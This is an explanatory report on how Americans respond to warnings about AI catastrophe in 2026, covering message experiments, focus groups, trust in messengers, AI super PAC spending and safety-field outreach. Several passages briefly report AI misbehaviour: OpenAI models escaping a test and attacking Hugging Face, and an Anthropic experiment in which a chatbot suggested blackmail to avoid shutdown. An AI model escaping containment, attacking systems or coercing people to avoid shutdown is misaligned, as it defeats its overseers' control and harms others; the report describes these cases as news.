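4. **Government action:** six specific policies, including federal testing of AI systems, compulsory reports of worrying incidents and a "kill switch" for a crisis.

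The script began with problems that listeners already recognised, so that they would trust the speaker when the subject turned to catastrophe. This did not work well enough in the first round, at the end of July. The script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

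For the August round, Engagious replaced the three company chiefs with a plain account of how OpenAI models had escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes the incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story had a sizeable persuasive effect and that future dangers no longer seemed like scaremongering.

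The incident gave listeners an example, missing from earlier warnings, to recall when they judged whether AI could escape control. It also prompted them to mention *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*, partly because the new script admitted that the danger sounded like Hollywood. In these groups, such associations seem to have given people a familiar way to understand the warning once they knew that something similar had really happened, although some campaigners fear that they make people dismiss it.

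Two rounds of focus groups can't prove that the incident made the difference. Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds, replacing the claim that AI is making people dumber, which AI users did not believe about themselves, with the more successful claim that AI is dehumanising. Its summary doesn't give the number of participants or their dial scores. It also doesn't describe any group that heard the same material in a different order, so the order remains untested, and a script that opened with the attack on Hugging Face might have done just as well.

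Engagious also played the groups a "techno-optimistic" script, whereas few studies of AI warnings have included an opposing argument. The groups doubted its promises of longer lives, abundant food and economic growth. But Engagious thought the script's arguments were weak, and a company that opposed regulation would presumably use stronger ones.

Participants also supported the six policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men worried that rules for American companies would leave China unrestricted, and most of these men favoured a binding international agreement. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them.

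### Why the results seem to conflict

These studies involved different questions and different people, though campaigners can cite them against one another. In one, an audience became more worried about extinction after an hour. Another shows that extinction is the worst subject to raise.

| Study | Audience | Outcome | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 500 Americans in the main round | Estimated probability of catastrophe | Average rise of about 1.3% |
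| Kestin and Soares | 89 people at a Harvard talk | Estimated probability of catastrophe | Average rise of about 6 points |
| Hou and colleagues | 97 Americans in the "Doomsday" condition | Opinion of AI's effect on society | More negative |
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 Americans and Britons | Ratings of existential and present harms | Existential up, present harms not reliably down |
| Palm and her colleagues | 3,165 Americans | Expected effects of AI and support for regulation | Expectations fell, support rose slightly |
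| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 Americans | Which message would best prompt action | Jobs and children ahead, extinction last |
| Engagious | Conservative and liberal focus groups | Reactions to a spoken script | A real incident persuaded people |

The same person could produce several of these results. A mother might read a warning about loss of control and raise her estimate of the chance of extinction from 10% to 15%, yet remain just as worried about faked images. If asked which message would make her write to her representative, she might pick the one about chatbots and children. In a study of belief, her answers would show that the warning worked. In a study of concern, they would be evidence that it doesn't distract people from other risks, and in a study of motivation, they would count against using extinction messages.

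The audiences also began with very different median estimates of the chance of catastrophe, 50% at Harvard before the talk and 11% among AI Impacts' participants. The Harvard audience had also chosen to hear about extinction, unlike most people who come across a headline, so its result is more useful for planning a lecture than an advertisement.

Two studies that measure the same thing may still compare it with different alternatives. Hoes and Gilardi compared people who read extinction headlines with people who read nothing, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues compared extinction messages with messages about children. A message can easily be more effective than no message but less effective than another one. A campaign that has already decided to buy an advertisement has to choose between messages, so the second comparison is closer to its decision.

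Nearly all the answers also came within minutes or, at Harvard, straight after the event. Research on other topics gives reason to doubt that such results carry over to ordinary life. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), one open conversation with a persuasive chatbot shifted people's views by 0.36 standard deviations, enough to move an average person past about 64% of those who had not had the conversation. People's views hardly changed when a chatbot instead slipped arguments into their everyday use over eight weeks. The persuasion was open in the first case and hidden in the second, so the comparison doesn't measure how fast an effect fades, but it does show that an experiment that requires people's attention can produce effects many times larger than those in daily life, which doesn't require it.

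### Whether to lead with everyday harms

Based on their results, Trippenbach and colleagues propose starting with jobs, children and relationships, which people already care about, and using that concern to push AI up the political agenda. They expect the resulting laws to protect against worse dangers too. If public anger about a teenager's suicide leads to compulsory safety tests before release, independent audits, liability for harm and protection for whistleblowers, the same rules and inspectors could later deal with systems that might escape control.

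Trippenbach and colleagues compare this with the environmental movement, as an illustration rather than a prediction. People who cared about dirty air, disappearing species or energy supplies had little in common at first, but their causes eventually came together as "the environment", and lasting policies followed.

Other campaigners reply that people angry about a particular harm will demand a remedy for that harm. A parent who fears that a chatbot will befriend her son may want an age limit, and may lose interest once she gets it. One volunteer who canvassed for Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York, worried that public feeling about AI could lead to ill-advised bans on its use in mental health care, which would do nothing about existential risk. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves warn that a campaign could stop at parental controls or symbolic bans, and that opponents could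 dismiss it as a moral panic.

The attack on Hugging Face strengthens this objection, because it happened before any customer was involved. Age limits, warning labels and rules for therapy chatbots apply to products that the public uses, so they would not have covered it. A rule requiring safety tests before release might not have helped either, because the failure happened during a test. A law that covers such cases has to address how companies contain systems they are still developing, and a campaign about children would have no obvious reason to ask for that.

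The message test covers only the first half of the strategy. It suggests that jobs and children are better openings than extinction, but respondents did not choose between remedies. Those who preferred the messages about children, for example, did not have to say whether an age limit would satisfy them. The focus groups tended to treat job losses as a private problem, which is a reason to doubt that even the first half works for jobs.

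The Engagious groups offer better evidence that everyday concerns can lead people to support suitable remedies. Participants who did not fear a future catastrophe still supported government tests, incident reports and a kill switch. But Engagious had presented those policies to them, and unprompted they might have asked for something else, such as a ban on data centres. A campaign that opens with children or jobs therefore needs to name the law it wants, because its audience may not connect a story about a chatbot with inspections of an AI company's laboratory.

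The opposite strategy, warning about extinction and little else, can raise belief in the danger, but Jain's poll suggests that belief alone does little to make AI a priority for voters. However, Hoes and Gilardi found that campaigners can mention extinction without making people care less about the harms they already see.

Researchers on AI's social effects have a different objection to frightening messages. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends that communicators move away from stories of inevitable harm and explain how people can design AI to reduce bias and serve the public. The institute tested its frames on 8,255 Americans in interviews, group discussions and survey experiments between December 2022 and August 2024. Its aims differ from those of people who fear extinction, and much about AI has changed since 2024. Its advice about inevitability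 could still apply to messages about extinction, because people who think nothing can stop the danger have no reason to support a law against it.

A fairly simple experiment could settle much of the dispute. Researchers could randomly assign people to a message about children, a message about loss of control, or a sequence that moves from one to the other, and tell half of each group about a specific law as well. A month later, they could ask everyone to choose between an age limit for chatbots and independent inspection of AI companies, and count how many had written to their representative about either. If people who heard only about children chose inspection as often as the rest, the fear that messages about children win support for the wrong remedies would seem exaggerated.

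## Who gives the warning and whether people believe them

Many of the best-known warnings about AI come from the people who build it. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, all called for more government oversight. Later that month, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies (29% answered "not so much" and 45% "none at all"), while 21% had some trust and 3% had a lot.

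Most people are worried about human survival anyway, and only 26% in *Politico*'s September survey thought AI leaders were warning of existential risk as a marketing stunt, according to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). Distrust can even add to the worry. Someone who considers these executives reckless has more reason to be frightened when they admit that they may lose control of their product, and is less likely to believe their assurances that their own company will handle the danger responsibly.

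### How listeners judge a speaker

In 1951 the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles attributed to different sources. They attributed one article, on whether atomic submarines were feasible, either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across four topics, the net share of students who moved towards the article's view was 23% when they trusted the source and about 7% when they didn't. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, apparently because the students no longer connected the argument with its source. A warning from a distrusted executive might therefore have more effect in the long run than it first appears to.

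The argument from expert worry did poorly in the AI Impacts survey, which suggests that expertise alone doesn't guarantee persuasion. Listeners also consider what a speaker stands to gain. In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster and her colleagues, a convicted criminal was more persuasive when he argued for giving prosecutors more power than when he argued for giving them less. It is reasonable to give extra weight to statements that go against the speaker's interest, but a self-interested warning can still be weak evidence of danger. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a listener puts the chance of serious danger from AI at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. A company chief then warns her about it. She thinks he would be 90% likely to do so if the danger were real and 60% likely if it weren't, because danger makes his product sound powerful. The warning multiplies her odds by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5,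 and her estimate rises to 14%. If the warning instead comes from an engineer who loses his job by speaking, she might think him 20% likely to speak if the danger were real and 2% likely if it weren't. Her odds then rise tenfold, and her estimate reaches 53%.

People are also more likely to take advice from someone like themselves. In 1965 Timothy Brock had paint salesmen recommend a different paint from the one a customer had chosen. Some salesmen said they had recently used about as much paint as the customer needed, and others said they had used twenty times as much. Customers more often followed the salesmen who had used a similar amount, although the others claimed more experience. A retired farmer may likewise be less willing to take a warning about AI from a young researcher in San Francisco than from someone more like himself.

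Finally, listeners notice whether speakers act on what they say. A 2018 study by Gordon Kraft-Todd and his colleagues covered a campaign for home solar panels in 58 Connecticut towns. Volunteers who had installed panels through the programme recruited about 63% more households than volunteers who had not. Executives who warn about AI while building it look inconsistent to listeners. They usually answer that a less careful rival would build it if they stopped, which may be true, but a listener can't easily tell it from an excuse. This may be one reason the company chiefs' warnings failed with conservatives in the first focus groups that Engagious (2026) ran.

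### The charge that fear sells

Some critics say that talk of extinction is a form of advertising. Brian Merchant, then a technology columnist at the *Los Angeles Times*, argued in March 2023 that when a company says its product might end the world, it also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful, and businesses may buy it for fear of falling behind. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel had already coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a seller's exaggerated claims and only adds that they are frightening.

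Other critics think the warnings are aimed at legislators. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, argued in October 2023 that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. A licensing system would cost a large company little, but could force a small developer who gives software away to shut down. Altman had proposed such a system to the US Senate that May. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a similar accusation against Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis. Meta gave its own models away at the time, so LeCun's employer also had an interest in the outcome.

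In 2025, David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of using fear to win favourable regulation. Citation Needed's *Public First*, part of a project tracking technology companies' political spending, reports that critics have the same suspicion about the election groups Anthropic funds.

A third complaint is about responsibility. In March 2023 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written an influential paper on the dangers of language models, responded to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They argued that talk of powerful future minds draws attention away from the companies that already exploit workers, flood the internet with synthetic text and images, and concentrate power in a few hands. They said regulators should hold those companies to account for what they do now. The headline experiments by Hoes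 and Gilardi don't settle this argument, because they tested readers rather than regulators.

These accusations partly conflict. A company that wants only to impress customers would prefer legislators to do nothing about its warnings, while one that wants licences needs legislators to believe them. Critics who make both accusations have to explain why a company would risk rules it can't fully control.

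### What the replies establish

Defenders of the warnings point out that people outside the companies give them too. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Hinton left Google before he began warning the public, and Bengio has spent his career mainly in universities. LeCun disagrees with them and thinks the fears are badly exaggerated. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, published a book on the problem of controlling AI three years before ChatGPT appeared. Norbert Wiener raised a version of the same problem before any of these companies existed.

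The companies therefore did not invent the warning, though they may still use it to sell things. The academics' independence does not make them right, since the three prizewinners disagree with one another. But academics can probably persuade the public more easily than the companies can. In October 2024, Pew Research Center found that 76% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's interest. Quinnipiac asked a different question, but the wording does not easily explain a gap as large as the one between Pew's 76% and Quinnipiac's 24%.

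Defenders also cite employees who gave something up to speak out. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he believed he would lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take such shares away. More recently, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic shortly before he was due to receive his first shares.

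A resignation like this is good evidence that the speaker is sincere. It is much weaker evidence that most colleagues agree, because employees who think the danger is small have no reason to resign over it. A sincere person can also be wrong, and someone whose friends all share a belief may find it easier to give up money than the belief.

The third reply is that much of the industry plays the danger down. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has called the risks overblown, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). The same story reports that share prices slipped on 14 September, the Monday after Amodei called for slower development, because a slowdown could reduce demand for chips and data centres. Investors should have welcomed his warning if talk of danger were simply good advertising.

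This undermines the idea of an industry-wide campaign of fear, but it is less useful for judging one company, because a laboratory with a reputation for caution could profit from warnings that hurt a chipmaker. OpenAI's own leaders disagree. Altman backed Amodei's call for a slower pace, while the company's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund the main political campaign against strict AI laws.

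Listeners have good reason to discount company leaders' warnings about AI, because the warnings may be marketing. But people with nothing to sell give the same warning, and knowing a company's motives wouldn't settle whether its systems are dangerous, so the warning is still worth checking against the evidence.

### Sceptics who do not question motives

Some sceptics accept that the warnings are sincere but disagree about how AI will change society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan set out a position between expecting superintelligence to remake the world and defending the status quo. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in how people and organisations work than on changes in capability.

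Kapoor and Narayanan had earlier used the example of electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after owners had rearranged their buildings and retrained their workers to use many small motors. A hospital that buys an excellent diagnostic system today likewise has to decide who checks its answers, who pays when it is wrong and what its doctors should do differently, and a better version of the system doesn't by itself make those changes quicker.

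Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematical proofs, and on open-ended ones. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume this would lead to superintelligence. They want institutional reform and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Someone who holds this view can support many safety measures and still think predictions of imminent extinction are wrong.

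Their argument works best for harms that depend on widespread adoption, such as mass unemployment. It is less reassuring about systems that companies are still developing. OpenAI was testing the models that attacked Hugging Face, so the attack did not depend on hospitals or banks first reorganising to use them. Resilience would still have helped, because better-defended computers are harder for anyone to break into, including an AI system.

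### Political money in the 2026 elections

Companies and donors on both sides also paid for organised campaigns. Much of the money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a count in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

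The larger network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. According to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, the network raised $80.8 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million. The network copied its strategy from the cryptocurrency industry, which spent heavily in 2024 to support friendly candidates of both parties and oppose critics.

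The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. It spends through one committee for each party. Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) puts one committee's spending at $18.5 million, and Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) puts the other's at $7.9 million. Public First's money also comes largely from the AI industry. Based on the donors listed in Transformer's *Public First* (2026), Anthropic employees supplied nearly two-thirds of the $4.9 million that the network's lead committee raised by the end of September, including $1 million from Amodei.

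| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | One light national set of rules | Stronger safeguards |
| Main known donors | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans | Anthropic and its employees |
| Spending on candidates | $37.6 million | $26.4 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores | $8.2 million against | $15.0 million in support |

The two networks account for about $64 million of the $79 million. Smaller committees and differences in counting presumably explain the rest. Both networks also work through non-profits that don't have to name their donors, so the full cost of the campaign was higher. In July CNBC reported that the two claimed to have raised more than $200 million. Public First's non-profit arm alone said it had raised $80 million, of which Anthropic gave $20 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

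*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending its gift on elections. The restriction probably makes little practical difference, because an organisation that uses one donor's money to pay for staff and research can spend more of its other donors' money on candidates.

The most expensive fight was over Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's RAISE Act, a law on the safety of advanced AI. He lost the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in June, although Public First spent nearly twice as much on the race as its opponent, Leading the Future. Leading the Future may have helped to keep Bores out of Congress, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In a victory speech quoted by Fortune (2026), Lasher said he would not take his "cues from either of you".

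The other races are weak evidence about the effect of the money. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, and Public First's candidates had won everywhere except in Bores's race, but groups that back favourites usually win. In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. The candidate it spent most on in a competitive race was Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans in close races lost, whichever AI network had backed them. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger about data centres helped the Democrats win control of Congress, but a national swing against the president's party would also have hurt these Republicans.

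Voters may not have known that they were hearing from the AI industry, which would have kept them from taking its motives into account. One of Leading the Future's committees spent about $372,000 on an advertisement that called a Texas candidate a "MAGA warrior" and did not explicitly mention AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Committee names such as American Mission, Think Big, and Jobs and Democracy don't suggest a connection to AI either.

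Advertisements like this can't persuade voters that AI is safe, but they might influence legislators. A state senator who watches a group spend $8 million against a colleague may decide not to sponsor an AI bill, and that decision wouldn't show up in election results. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and the polls support him if he meant that it had failed to improve the industry's reputation.

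This kind of campaign harms the safety side in a different way. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) quotes Molly White, the technology critic behind Citation Needed, as saying that the contest "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Voters who see it that way may treat even a university's warning about loss of control as one company's attack on another.

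### From "hoax" to guardrails

Opponents of the warnings also try to discredit the people who give them, for example by calling them "doomers". The word began as internet slang for people who expected society to collapse, especially because of oil shortages or climate change. In debates about AI, it is used for both a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% and a campaigner who considers it almost certain. It also implies that their conclusions come from a gloomy temperament and that listeners therefore don't need to examine their reasons.

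*I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks has spoken of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden administration officials. When Coxon's warning spread in September, Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, connected with the elections and competition from open-source AI. Advance publicity for Coxon's message can't explain why most Americans were already worried.

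In his "hoax" posts of 14 September, President Trump accused Democrats of stirring up panic and put fears of AI in the same category as climate change and the investigation into his 2016 campaign's links with Russia. The only guardrail AI needed, he wrote, was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also asked why company heads would want regulation, meaning this as a reason for suspicion. The experiment with the convict suggests that many listeners would instead trust executives more for arguing against their own interests.

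His position that day was more mixed than the word "hoax" suggests. He also said his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, which implies that an AI company can do something bad enough for a government to prevent. In June he had signed an order on AI oversight.

By November Trump had stopped dismissing the risk outright, but he still opposed strong rules. Early that month, Reuters quoted him in *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (November 2026) saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (November 2026). "Guardrails" is vague enough that his supporters could take it as approval of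 safety measures and the industry could take it as a promise that it would be left alone.

### Why liberals became more worried

In 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity. By 2026, the figure had risen to 61% among liberals but had barely changed among conservatives, at 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

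One explanation is that people take their opinions from their party. In experiments Geoffrey Cohen published in 2003, students judged a welfare policy largely by which party they thought supported it, even when a generous policy was said to have the backing of the party that would normally oppose it. Trump has championed the AI industry since he returned to office in January 2025, so he could have led Republicans to like AI.

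General opinions of AI fit this explanation fairly well. In an April 2026 poll, 53% of Republicans and 57% of those who identified with Trump's MAGA movement viewed AI favourably, while 61% of Democrats viewed it unfavourably (Fox News' *Meta's $600B AI investment could reshape jobs and America's workforce* (2026)). In a Harris Poll that Axios (2026) reported in May, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year. A few days after the "hoax" posts, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

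The trend on extinction fits less well. If conservatives were simply following Trump, their concern should have fallen, but it fell by only one point. Alarming news may have raised it while Trump's enthusiasm lowered it by about the same amount. Liberals had no clear lead to follow. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* noted earlier in the year that Democrats had not settled on a strategy for AI. Liberals may have reacted against Trump and the technology executives who courted him, but then they were taking their cue from their opponents.

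Republican voters have also disagreed with Trump on AI policy. His administration wanted to override state AI laws, but three surveys in 2025 by the Institute for Family Studies (2026), a conservative-leaning research group, found overwhelming opposition in both parties. In Utah, the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, to drop a bill on AI transparency. He refused, attacked the AI industry's political spending and won his race for the state senate, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). One local race can't prove much, but it shows that a Republican could defy the president on AI safety and still win.

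Age is another possible explanation, because younger Americans lean left and many fear for their first jobs. The Harris Poll allows a rough check. In it, 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their careers and wages, an eight-point gap. Among Generation Z, the youngest adults, 42% expected such harm to people like them, compared with 33% of millennials, the least worried generation. Even if Generation Z's share were 20 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, and millennials' share 20 points lower, this would create a gap of only 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 points. Age therefore explains little of the difference on jobs, and there is no obvious reason for it to explain more of the difference on extinction.

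Trust in the messenger could also matter. In Pew's 2024 survey, 88% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans had confidence in scientists, so a warning from Hinton or Bengio should carry more weight with Democrats. But Democrats already trusted scientists more in 2023, when hundreds of researchers signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, and liberals were still no more worried than conservatives that year. This explanation works only if the scientists' warnings have reached many more liberals since then.

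Party loyalty probably explains more about whether Americans like AI than about whether they fear it. Most Trump voters in the *Politico* poll saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, but they answered around the time he was calling that risk a hoax, so many may not have heard him yet. Polling the same people again after his November remarks could help show how many take their views from him, because those voters should have become more willing to accept guardrails, with little change among those who had made up their own minds.

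## How the field has tried to reach the public

For most of its history, the AI safety field barely tried to persuade ordinary voters. Over a decade, its donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging governments, universities and other elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). Large-scale public outreach began only in 2023. The field's most successful videos have each drawn millions of views, but campaigners rarely know whether viewers changed their minds or took any action.

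### Why the field kept quiet

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that early members of the field wanted to work as quietly as possible, partly because public or political attention might encourage others to build superintelligence first. This fear was partly justified. Bostrom's 2014 best-seller *Superintelligence* helped to motivate the founding of OpenAI a year later, though somebody might have founded a similar company anyway. Once ChatGPT had made the technology famous, silence could no longer prevent a race, so this reason for avoiding attention became much weaker.

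Others feared that public warnings would cause panic. The 2022 post *Alignment is hard. Communicating that, might be harder* described a rough consensus among effective altruists that blunt public talk about AI risk would cause "social havoc". Its examples were a stock market collapse and people breaking laws because they believed the end was near and nothing mattered. Most Americans now worry about AI and human survival, and nothing of the kind has happened. The post also recognised that silence had a drawback, since people who could help solve the problem might never hear about it.

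Violence by individuals has been a more realistic fear. On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written online about existential risk from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, a protest group. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer points out that climate campaigners have warned of catastrophe for decades without provoking the violence one might expect if such warnings reliably radicalised people. One attack can't settle whether they do, but it gave the field's opponents an obvious criticism, and an OpenAI executive soon blamed the rhetoric of "doomers".

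People in the field also worried that their ideas would degrade as they spread. Holden Karnofsky made this argument in 2023. Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, has given an example. Few people watched his video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. Anyone who saw only the new title would have got a more lurid idea of the experiment than its main result supports.

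Another fear was that AI safety would become a partisan cause. Felix De Simone, an organiser at PauseAI's American branch, used to campaign on climate change and saw that issue become partisan. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* he says the field must avoid this "at all costs". It has partly happened already, since liberals are now much more worried than conservatives, though outreach may not be the cause. *The current AI strategic landscape* calls a split between left and right almost inevitable. But the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has won signatures from both sides for a declaration on keeping humans in charge of AI, including those of Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck on the right and Bernie Sanders and Ralph Nader on the left.

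Many people in the field thought a few officials and engineers mattered far more than millions of voters, so they took jobs in AI companies, governments and think tanks. Transformer credits this "inside game" with a role in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the British government's AI Security Institute and parts of the European Union's AI Act. Donald Trump later rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its law. Officials who had been persuaded in private could not protect a policy when a new government took office, and few voters knew enough about it to object.

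Some insiders had doubts before these reversals. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked 17 experts what mistakes the field had made. According to Transformer, they mainly complained that the field was too theoretical in its arguments and too insular. One of them, the researcher Richard Ngo, said outsiders find it hard to trust a group's stated motives when its actions look much like an attempt to gain power.

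### From open letters to a best-seller

In March 2023 more than 1,000 people, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, signed an open letter asking developers to pause work on the largest AI systems for at least six months. Later that month Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *TIME* that he expected everyone on Earth to die if somebody built a sufficiently powerful AI under existing conditions. The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement in May. These texts took few resources to produce and drew worldwide coverage, but the attention faded. Early in 2025 Wilson, who campaigns for more outreach, complained that the major media had mostly stopped covering existential risk.

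The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, spent two decades on technical research and treated persuading the public as a distraction. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and communications ahead of research, because it no longer expected researchers to solve alignment in time. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Soares toured to promote the book, and in February 2026 both men met Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices.

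Jeffrey Ladish made a similar change on a smaller scale. He left Anthropic in 2022 and founded Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies how AI systems can evade human control. After a couple of years, he decided there was plenty of this research but too few people to explain it. He has since appeared in a popular video with Sanders and in the trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary about the threat from superhuman AI. The trailer had 5.8 million views on YouTube by April 2026.

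Protest groups have reached far fewer people directly. In March 2026, a march in San Francisco called Stop the AI Race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American branch, has said that those who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". Michaël Trazzi, who organised the march, had earlier gone on hunger strike for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices because he thought a company could easily ignore a one-day protest.

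More established organisations worry about being associated with angry campaigners. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to lead its public engagement. It parted with him just over two weeks later, after clips emerged of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut the technology down.

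### Paying for video

Campaigners have put much of their recent effort into video, because many people now get their information that way. They can build their own channels or pay creators who already have an audience. ControlAI, a British non-profit, has tried both. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the videos on ControlAI's own channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One video that ControlAI paid another channel to make drew 1.6 million, and an episode of the popular science show SciShow that it sponsored drew 1.8 million.

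80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, launched the video channel AI in Context in 2025. Its first video was about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress runs out of control within a few years. The team expected the video to get 15,000 to 50,000 views, and by December it had 8.9 million. A second video, about an episode in which Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", got 2.7 million. Including staff time, the first video cost about $160,000 and the second about $174,000.

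Other organisations train creators. The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen for eight weeks and required at least 60% of their output to be about AI's effects on society. Frame's *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* reports more than 260 pieces of content and an estimated 7 million views. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month, or $1.2 million a year. That would be about a seventh of what the industry's main super PAC network spent against Alex Bores alone.

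An unusual programme called Plz Don't Kill Us, partly funded by MIRI, took place in July 2026. Nearly 60 creators lived rent-free for a month in a Berkeley conference centre and had to post a short video every day or leave. The organisers told them they did not have to mention AI, hoping that those who became popular would later speak sincerely about it to their own audiences. Transformer's article *Plz Don't Kill Us* describes a fashion creator with more than 1.3 million followers who went on to post about the attack on Hugging Face. Most participants never went viral. The organisers said they would welcome sceptical videos, but Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of videos and saw none that argued against taking existential risk seriously.

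That uniformity matters because critics call these programmes astroturfing, meaning a paid campaign that imitates a spontaneous one. The investor Marc Andreessen, a major donor to the industry's political campaign, said "unaccountable dark money" was behind them. One participant conceded that the programmes fitted the technical definition. Creators can take money and still hold sincere opinions, but viewers can't judge for themselves unless they know who is paying.

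### How to compare outreach by cost

A campaigner with $100,000 might want to know whether to pay for a documentary, a podcast or a hundred short clips. Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, proposed a common measure. They start with the number of minutes people spent watching, multiply it by three weights for quality, and divide the result by the cost:

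(views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm) ÷ dollars

Qa, the quality of the audience, is 1 for a person chosen at random from the whole world and higher for viewers with more influence, money or relevant talent. Qf, for fidelity, reflects how important the message is and how well the video conveys it, with the average video by the British YouTuber Robert Miles set at 1. Qm measures how closely the message matches the evaluator's views, from 1 for exactly the message the evaluator would choose to −1 for the opposite. Where creators did not supply data, Abramovitch and Chen assumed that people watched a third of each video.

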